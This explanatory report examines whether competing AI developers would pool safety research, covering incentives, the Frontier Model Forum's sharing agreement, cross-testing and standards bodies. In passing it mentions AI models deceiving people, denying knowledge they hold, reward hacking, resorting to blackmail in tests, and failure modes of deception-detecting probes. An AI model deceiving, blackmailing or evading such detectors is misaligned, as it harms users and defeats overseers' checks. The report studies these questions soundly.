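# Safety research consortia among competing AI developers: incentives, defection and stability

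## What is a safety research consortium, and what would its members share?

A safety research consortium is a standing arrangement in which competing AI developers agree to share specified safety research under common rules, normally in confidence, and keep the rest of their work private. The developers considered here are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable AI models.

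Suppose three such companies, Firms A, B and C, form a consortium, and researchers at Firm A then find a better way to detect deception in a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, which excludes ordinary mistakes. Firm A's detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text and returns a score. Running the probe takes little extra computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway.

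Firm A would share the finding itself. One published example is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which presents Google DeepMind's work on probes as a case study for other frontier developers. These probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception, but the technique is the same. The paper reports that a probe which averages its score over a whole input fails on very long inputs, because hundreds of thousands of harmless words dilute the score of a short harmful request. A probe that looks for the highest-scoring stretch of text does much better, and any developer with its own model could use that finding.

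Firm A would share its evidence along with the finding. The simplest averaging probe missed 14% of attacks in short inputs and 99% in long ones, while the design that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3% of attacks in long inputs. Evidence about deception is harder to produce because it requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which Smith and colleagues argue the field lacks. For instance, a model that researchers have told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Firms B and C would therefore need to know how Firm A made and labelled its examples, as well as its detector's score.

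Firm A would also share the conditions under which the detector fails, which may be more useful to its rivals than the finding itself. Researchers usually grade such detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training. It also cites an average of 0.376 across four models, on material outside the probes' original domain, after the models had been trained further with reinforcement learning. Nobody had trained those models to evade the probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.12 for a standard probe on one set of lies, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it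 demonstrably can answer. A detector with that score mostly ranks honest answers as more suspicious than lies. If Firm B received only the finding and the high scores, it could unknowingly install a detector that fails in this way on the lies it most needs to catch.

Firm A would not share its code, its training data or its production settings, such as the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes partly on user traffic, with personal details removed, and on data from Gemini's later training. Their paper describes these data sets in some detail, and a consortium member could likewise describe its data without sharing it.

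In the type of consortium described here, members pool their fundamental research, and each firm keeps its own engineering work. Pooling means that each member shares its results in an agreed field with all the others. Fundamental research means findings about why and when a method works, which any developer could apply. Engineering work is the code, data, training recipes, infrastructure and product methods that turn findings into a working system.

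### Where research ends and engineering begins

That division is harder to make in practice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that research ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure. They give this as one reason explicit research collaboration between AI institutions was rare.

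The Gemini probes illustrate the difficulty. Kramár and colleagues looked for a new design because the internal data from inputs of up to a million tokens (word fragments) did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and training on such long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Their overall error figure also depends on a product decision to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since true attacks are rare and the company wants almost never to flag innocent users. A rival would need to know this weighting to interpret the figure, but it reveals something about how Google wants its product to behave.

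The same team also ran an automated search with Google's AlphaEvolve system, which generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs that the team singled out take the highest score, but the later one adds complicated machinery that nobody designed by hand. It is unclear whether such a program counts as a finding. Any developer could apply it, as with fundamental research, but there is good evidence that it works and only a partial explanation of why, which makes it look more like engineering.

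A third example, older and much more consequential, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it as a way of making models do what people want. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that it also makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so companies would want it even if they had no interest in catastrophic risk. People disagree about how much the research sped up commercial AI. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one participant guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The opposing view was that RLHF added only modestly to what ordinary training on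 good sample dialogues would have achieved. Neither side could measure the effect, and a consortium would face the same uncertainty when deciding in advance what to share.

Dual-use research here means safety research that also makes models more capable or more profitable. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe safety and capability as entangled: some safety measures advance capabilities, and others need advanced capabilities to work. The definitions above cannot settle such cases, so members would have to agree on a list of fields and would probably disagree about borderline ones.

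### What sets a research pool apart

Frontier developers can cooperate on safety in many ways, and press reports tend not to distinguish between them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, from joint testing to shared computing power. Exchanging alignment methods comes closest to research pooling. Four other arrangements are easy to confuse with research pooling.

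The most familiar form of cooperation is sharing threat reports, which is part of the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. A firm that shares a threat report tells its rivals that a particular attack or weakness exists, but they still have to work out a defence, possibly each on its own. In a research pool, the firm that worked out the defence would explain it to the others.

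Standard-setting means agreeing on what a model or a company must achieve. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a joint standards body modelled on the US self-regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Such a body could require all members to test their models for deception without requiring them to disclose how their tests work.

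An agreement to pause development restricts what firms do without adding to their knowledge. In one scheme that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models until they have adequate precautions in place. Under the scheme, they are also asked not to publish related research in the meantime, which is nearly the opposite of pooling it. The idea has had some prominent support. According to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, a Norwegian news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly backed the call.

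Merging projects is the closest form of cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This assistance would presumably include engineering work. Members of a research pool, by contrast, continue to compete, with separate models, products and customers.

### Public, private and club goods

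Economists sort goods by two questions: does one person's use leave less for others, and can the owner keep others out? Blomquist and colleagues give international examples. An oil reserve is a private good, because a barrel burned is gone and the owner can refuse to sell. A stable climate is a public good: everyone enjoys it at once and nobody can be shut out. A satellite network is a club good, something many can use at once but from which the operator can exclude outsiders. (Ocean fish stocks, which run down with use but are open to all, make up the remaining case, the common good.)

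Firms B and C can use Firm A's finding about deception without using it up. If Firm A publishes the finding, it can't exclude anyone from using it, so the finding becomes a public good. If Firm A tells only B and C, under a confidentiality agreement, the finding becomes a club good. Sharing it still doesn't use it up, but the members can now exclude others, which lets them make access conditional on contributing.

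Because of this conversion, university researchers and smaller developers lose access to work that they could have used or checked for errors. The conversion is also incomplete, because the knowledge becomes a club good but much of the safety it produces remains a public good. If the detector prevents a serious accident, people everywhere benefit, including the customers of firms outside the consortium.

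In economics, a spillover is the part of the benefit from one firm's research that other firms get without paying. Spillovers invite free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to provide too little AI safety for this reason, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety work and captures only some of the benefit. A consortium can exclude free riders who are not members, but it has more trouble with a member who takes the shared results and holds back its own. Such a member is defecting, which means breaking the consortium's rules for private gain. Members can defect by withholding, leaking, misusing pooled results or leaving after taking them.

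### Why each firm withholds if the game is played once

An example shows the temptation. Firm A and Firm B each have one useful safety finding and must decide whether to share it without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative and stand for the total value to each firm, counting both safer products and competitive position.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
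| **Firm A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both firms share, each has two findings and gets a payoff of 3. If neither shares, each has only its own finding and gets 1. If only one shares, the firm that withholds has two findings and gets 5, while the firm that shares still has one, gives up its advantage for nothing in return, and gets 0.

If Firm B shares, Firm A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If Firm B withholds, Firm A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Firm A does better by withholding in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so does Firm B. Both therefore withhold and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shared. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists call a situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

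Trusting Firm B does not give Firm A a reason to share here. Askell and colleagues set out the general condition that a firm should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected value than defecting, given the probability *p* that the other firm cooperates. With the numbers above, sharing has an expected value of 3*p* and withholding has an expected value of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so withholding is always better by 1 + *p*. This advantage grows as Firm A becomes more confident that Firm B will share.

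The result depends on the payoff of 5 for withholding alone. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, argue that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which competitors can share with little or no loss of competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. If they are right, a firm gains much less by withholding alone. If that payoff is 2.5, a firm does better by sharing whenever it expects its rival to share. Both sharing and both withholding are then equilibria, and trust starts to matter, because sharing has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above two thirds. But they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and their main examples of research that competitors can share are verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.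 For a detector that also makes a product cheaper to run or easier to sell, the payoff for withholding alone may be closer to 5.

The table also simplifies by describing a single exchange between two firms. Firms that expect to deal with each other again have something to lose by cheating, and with three or more firms, each must also decide whether to join at all. The table also treats sharing as all or nothing. Askell and colleagues concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. Firm A could share its finding and its best scores but not mention the models on which the detector gives reversed results. Firm B might discover the omission only after installing the detector, and would then struggle to show that Firm A had known about the problem.

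## What do AI developers share with one another now?

Frontier developers already exchange some safety information, mostly about attacks, weaknesses and test results, but none of their publicly known arrangements is a research pool. They also publish some fundamental safety research, as Google DeepMind did with its probes, but rivals can use published work without having to give anything in return.

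### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) comes closest to a standing consortium. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same six appear in its May 2026 policy brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

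The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) gives three criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and has "clear intentions to contribute". The last criterion does little to prevent free riding, since a company can intend to contribute when it joins and share very little afterwards.

On 28 March 2025 the FMF announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety and security information with one another. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

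- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A member might share what it knows about a hacking group and its methods.
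- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Capabilities of concern are probably the most awkward of these for competitors to discuss. If one member tells the others that its unreleased model has become much better at hacking, it warns them of a danger their own models may soon pose, but also shows them roughly how far ahead it is.

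The agreement therefore limits what recipients can do with the information. The FMF's brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Most are explicitly limited to safety or security purposes. For example, a member may generate artificial training data to close a known safety gap in its model, but it may not use a rival's report to make its product more competitive. Anyone outside the company would find it hard to tell these uses apart, because the same engineers may work on both.

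Members may use the information they receive under the agreement for nine purposes, including "safety research". The FMF's public descriptions do not mention any obligation to share discoveries made with that information, so the agreement does not appear to be a research pool.

If Firm A found a phrasing that reliably evaded its deception detector, the phrasing would count as a vulnerability and Firm A could share it. Firm A could probably also report that averaging detectors fail on long inputs, since an attacker could exploit that flaw by padding a request with harmless text. But a better detector design, with the evidence for why it works, does not fit easily into any of the three categories.

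In practice, developers may share somewhat more than this. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". The FMF did not describe these protocols, but they might include explanations of how a defence works. The FMF had also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. This joint work is the closest the FMF is known to have come to pooling research.

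The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) considers the first year of its information exchange a success and says it has led to concrete improvements at member firms. The FMF has given no examples of these improvements and no figures for how much each company shared or how quickly. The text of the agreement does not appear in any of the FMF's public descriptions of it, including the overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*. Sharing is voluntary, and the FMF has legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Outsiders do not know whether a member that misuses information faces any penalty, or whether a member that only receives information can stay in indefinitely.

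There is a reasonable case for keeping the agreement narrow. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that well-defined categories bring together the teams working on a particular risk and give them information they can act on, while an open-ended mandate can overwhelm them with material of little value. It also warns that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that companies will hold back if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. If the FMF is right, a research pool would be harder to sustain than the present agreement, because research findings are broader than threat reports and often worth more to a competitor.

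The Frontier Model Forum wants to expand, mainly by adding participants and tools. Its February 2026 plans include a trial exchange with non-member frontier companies and sharing safety tools too sensitive to release publicly. Sharing tools would bring it closer to joint engineering than to a pool of fundamental research.

### Information about copied models

In spring 2026 three FMF members, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, began using it for a more commercial purpose. According to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which relays a Bloomberg report, they started sharing information about rivals that were copying their models by distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can produce a similar system at a much lower price, because the copier avoids some of the cost of the original.

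City AM presents the exchange as an effort to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI had warned the US government about developers such as DeepSeek, and some American businesses, including Pinterest and Airbnb, had been trying out Chinese models. A distilled copy of a model may lack the original's safeguards, so the exchange could also have some value for safety. It is unclear exactly what the companies tell one another, or whether they do so under the March 2025 agreement. Distillation could arguably count as unauthorised access to a model, which that agreement treats as a threat.

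The incentives favour sharing much more here than in the two-firm example above, where each firm gained by withholding its finding. A cheap copy of OpenAI's model can take customers from Anthropic and Google too, so OpenAI has good reason to want all three to recognise the copier. Telling Anthropic which accounts look suspicious does not help Anthropic build a better model than OpenAI's. The exchange shows that fierce competitors can quickly set up a confidential channel when they face the same outside rival, but it is weak evidence about research pooling because they had little to lose by using the channel.

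### The OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes the aim as finding problems that each company's own tests may have missed. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were publicly available, so neither company gave the other access to an unreleased system. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe how the models behaved with less protection than ordinary customers would have had.

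Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made more mistakes.

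A company has little obvious reason to exaggerate when it reports that a competitor's model is better aligned than its own, so the finding about o3 is more believable than a favourable self-assessment would have been. But the companies chose their own tests, and different tests might have produced a different ranking.

The exercise gave each company an outside check on its models and some knowledge of how a competitor tests for safety. Neither had to explain how it had made its own models safer. Anthropic could not learn from the test results why o3 did well, because the answer lay in OpenAI's training methods. In a research pool, OpenAI would have shared any general findings that explained the result. Because the two companies published their results, they gained no lasting advantage over developers that had not taken part.

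Shortly after the tests, and before the results came out, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was standard industry practice. It called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

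These accounts are partly compatible, since the same access can be used for both safety tests and product development. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. In an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zaremba also said that the industry needed to work out how to set a standard for safety and collaboration despite the competition for talent, users and products.

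### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry so that the organisation could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

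Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally hoped for federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before the government became more involved.

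Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they had already made, and accredit the auditors who check them. As of September, the working group had not decided who could join the authority, whether it would run tests itself, or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that already tests some frontier models. The authority's enforcement powers were also unclear. The group had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

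Critics objected to letting leading companies write rules for their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports a similar worry that the standards could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly. Meta and many of those developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new institutions.

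The authority does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026, though the companies' hoped-for launch date has not yet passed.

Companies could meet the authority's standards without disclosing their methods to one another, so it will not be a research pool even if it launches as planned. If it ran its own tests, it would need to learn a good deal from each company about which methods work and where they fail. This knowledge would be valuable to every member, but the companies would have to agree separately on whether the authority could share it with their rivals.

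A related set of promises has more signatories but does even less to spread knowledge between companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House in September 2026. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, so it mainly concerns how each company runs its own operations.

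### Agreeing on what not to publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted a joint statement about research they had decided to keep mostly secret (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

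*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that led to a statement from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency called for faster upgrades to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Separately, it joined other federal offices in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. In Saturday's statement, the two companies explained that the privately disclosed weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published work and did not affect the new standards.

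Two competitors thus agreed on what to tell the public and what to withhold, with the government involved throughout. A research consortium would need similar discipline, because its members would have to keep one another's findings confidential. But the companies did not say that they had shown each other their methods, or whether they had found the same weaknesses. Each may know only the outline of the other's work. If so, the detailed findings are not even a club good, because each company is keeping its own from its rival as well as from the public.

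Anthropic and OpenAI also have a different reason for secrecy than a research pool would. They are withholding methods that attackers could use, to give defenders time to upgrade. Members of a pool would withhold useful safety findings from outsiders so that companies had a reason to contribute. Withholding attack methods is easier to defend in public, but the methods can't stay secret forever. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could too, and the companies themselves point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

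Secrecy caused problems even in this relatively favourable case. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said how serious the weaknesses were. The lack of detail led to speculation, including rumours that common forms of encryption were completely broken. Independent cryptographers could not check the companies' reassurances.

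### How the arrangements compare

The FMF's agreement would need the fewest changes to become a research pool, because its members already have a confidential channel and rules on how they may use what they receive. They would have to add a category for findings about why safety methods work, and a duty to contribute to it. The duty would be a much larger change than the category, since all the sharing the FMF has described so far is voluntary.

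| Arrangement | What the parties share | Who receives it | What binds the parties | Does it pool fundamental research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement, March 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | The six member firms | A signed voluntary agreement that limits use; its text is not public | No. Members may use the information in research, with no known duty to share the results |
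| Distillation exchange, spring 2026 | Information about rivals that copy their models | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, through the FMF | No publicly known terms | No. It mainly protects products from copying |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation, summer 2025 | Access for testing, and the test results | Both companies, then the public | An arrangement for one round of tests | No. The results show how models behave, without the training methods behind them |
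| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Common standards, and possibly incident reports and test results | Undecided | Undecided, including any enforcement powers | No. It would say what companies must achieve and leave the methods to them |
| Joint cryptography statement, December 2026 | A common public account and a policy of not publishing methods | The public gets the statement, and the US government gets reports of the weaknesses | A public commitment, made in consultation with the government | No. There is no sign that the companies exchanged their methods |

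## Why would a company share safety research with rivals, and why would it not?

A company that shares safety research can get its rivals' results in return, and may prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But it gives up the advantage of being the only one to know. Whether the benefits outweigh that loss depends largely on the kind of result being shared.

### What a company gains by sharing

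The simplest gain from sharing is less duplicated work. If Firms A, B and C all need a way to detect deception and don't tell one another what they have tried, each pays for its own team, and all three may run the same failed experiments. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, points out that secrecy also wastes the time of researchers outside the companies, who have to guess what the companies are working on. A confidential pool would solve this problem for its members, but outside researchers would still have to guess.

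Members also gain access to results they might never have found themselves. This is worth most when the firms are good at different things.

Sharing can also protect a company from a rival's accident. If Firm B's model causes a disaster, regulators may restrict Firm A's models too, and Firm A's customers may lose faith in AI generally. Nuclear operators face a similar risk from one another's accidents. Firm A can't remove this risk by making its own models safer, so it has a selfish reason to help Firm B. The September 2026 calls for slower development suggest that developers see a common danger. The four biggest, which rarely agree on anything, all backed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

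### Do customers blame one company or all of them?

Strawberry Calm, a user of the online forum LessWrong, argues that this shared exposure gives companies a reason to share safety research even while keeping capability research secret. The argument depends on two differences between safety and capability failures.

Anthropic gains from OpenAI's capability failures but loses from OpenAI's safety failures, because customers may blame the whole industry for a safety failure. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude can, and the customer switches. If ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude is any safer, because such failures are rare and a short trial would probably reveal none. The customer may then give up on AI altogether.

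The other difference is that customers can switch to another supplier after a model gives them a poor answer, but not after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

A hypothetical example shows when a firm gains by sharing safety research with a rival. Suppose that being the only firm with a safety finding would bring Firm A $40 million in extra sales, and that a serious accident at Firm B would cost Firm A $1 billion. If sharing the finding would cut the chance of that accident by 2 percentage points, it would save Firm A $20 million on average, so Firm A would do better to keep the finding to itself. If sharing would cut the chance by 5 points, it would save Firm A $50 million on average, so Firm A would do better to share the finding even if it got nothing in return.

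Strawberry Calm also predicts that companies will spend too little on safety research because of spillovers. The industry would then share more than might be expected but be less safe than it should be, though the paper says this prediction could be completely wrong.

One reader replied that safety research mostly improves the product, mainly by stopping models from refusing harmless requests while they still refuse dangerous ones. Customers don't care whether a model is unable or unwilling to help, and a competitor can easily show them the difference by answering a request the other model refused. If so, companies would have the usual commercial reason to keep safety research secret.

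The counter-reply was that this picture of safety research was about a year out of date. The picture seems fair for research on deception, where failures are rarer and harder to demonstrate, but newer safety research can also improve the product. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. Businesses would pay for a model that does this less. A commenter on the post argued that customers care about such everyday failures but not about a particular supplier's contribution to catastrophic risk, which falls on everyone whichever supplier they choose. If so, companies have the least to lose by sharing research that is useful only against catastrophes, though many techniques probably help with everyday failures too.

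Some experimental evidence suggests that people blame AI in general for one AI's misconduct. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked about 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. People who read that version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was about as strong for humans as for chatbots. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions concerned all AIs or all humans. The AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans.

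These results support the claim that one company's failure can hurt its rivals, but the stories did not mention any AI developer, so participants had no brand to blame. Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which an AI's wrong decisions about welfare payments damaged people's view of other AIs doing similar work. Wrong decisions are closer to capability failures, so Strawberry Calm may have drawn the contrast too sharply.

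Blame sometimes falls on a single company. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, one participant in the discussion of the closed-door post saw many news articles vilifying Claude and thought the press was punishing Anthropic for its openness. Rivals with enough access can also demonstrate some differences in safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models.

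### Why companies withhold research

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research secret for commercial reasons. The most obvious reason is that business customers want reliable models, and a company with a reputation as the only safe choice would lose that advantage by explaining its methods. A company may also expect stricter regulation and want to be the first to comply. Sharing research confidentially within a consortium would not remove these motives, because the other members are the rivals each company wants to beat.

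Some safety research is dual-use, meaning it also makes AI more capable. One participant in the discussion estimated that scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work too difficult for people to check unaided, makes up a large share of the companies' safety research and is also quite useful for capabilities. A company might withhold such work to avoid speeding up AI development everywhere or to keep the improvement for itself, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

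Legal risk gives companies another reason not to share safety research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies have an incentive not to study or publicise problems that could affect how regulators treat their products. They add that releasing records of how AI systems behave in use may expose companies to liability. Sharing research confidentially might not help much, since a message warning rivals about a flaw could later be used as evidence that the sender knew about it.

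A pool would do more to ease the fear of bad publicity, because telling a few rivals in confidence is less likely to cause a scandal than telling everyone. According to the closed-door post, a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A company may also hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it.

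Much safety research probably goes unpublished because publishing takes a lot of effort and small improvements may not seem worth a paper. The closed-door post suggests that such mundane reasons account for most unpublished safety research. A pool could accept rough notes instead of finished papers, which would make contributing less work.

Some research is also dangerous to publish. Details of a successful jailbreak help attackers, and early findings can cause false alarms. Some researchers worry that published descriptions of misbehaving AIs will end up in training data and make later models more likely to misbehave. A pool with few members and good security would reduce all these risks, though a leak would bring them back.

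### How much research stays private?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research they withhold, and counts of published papers can't show it. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 papers and notes on safety and reliability from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medical settings, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. That small difference is weak evidence that companies avoid subjects that could embarrass them.

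Most of the direct evidence comes from insiders' accounts, which *On closed-door AI safety research* collects. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but conceded that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was describing a much broader body of work, mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse.

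The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. The embargo was not specific to safety, and the company still publishes some useful safety research, such as its detailed 2026 paper on probes.

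Anthropic appears to be more open. In late 2023, a prominent member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher later gave a similar account, adding that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of publishing it.

These accounts are good evidence that all three companies keep some safety research private, but much weaker evidence of how much they keep private or how often they do so for commercial reasons.

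### Crash data from self-driving cars

Researchers have studied the problem more systematically among companies that develop self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees, mostly engineers, researchers or managers, worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The team sorted the interviewees' statements into themes and traced how each organisation collected, labelled and used its data.

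The interviewees all agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that autonomous cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". They did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, since most already blurred faces in their recordings.

Their main concern was that crash data would show competitors how they designed their cars. It could reveal four things:

- What the company considers dangerous. One team searched its data for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision.
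- How its machine learning system works. The way a company collects and labels data gives clues about its sensors and software, including unreleased prototypes.
- Where its cars fail, and what the company is doing about it.
- Who might be legally responsible for an accident.

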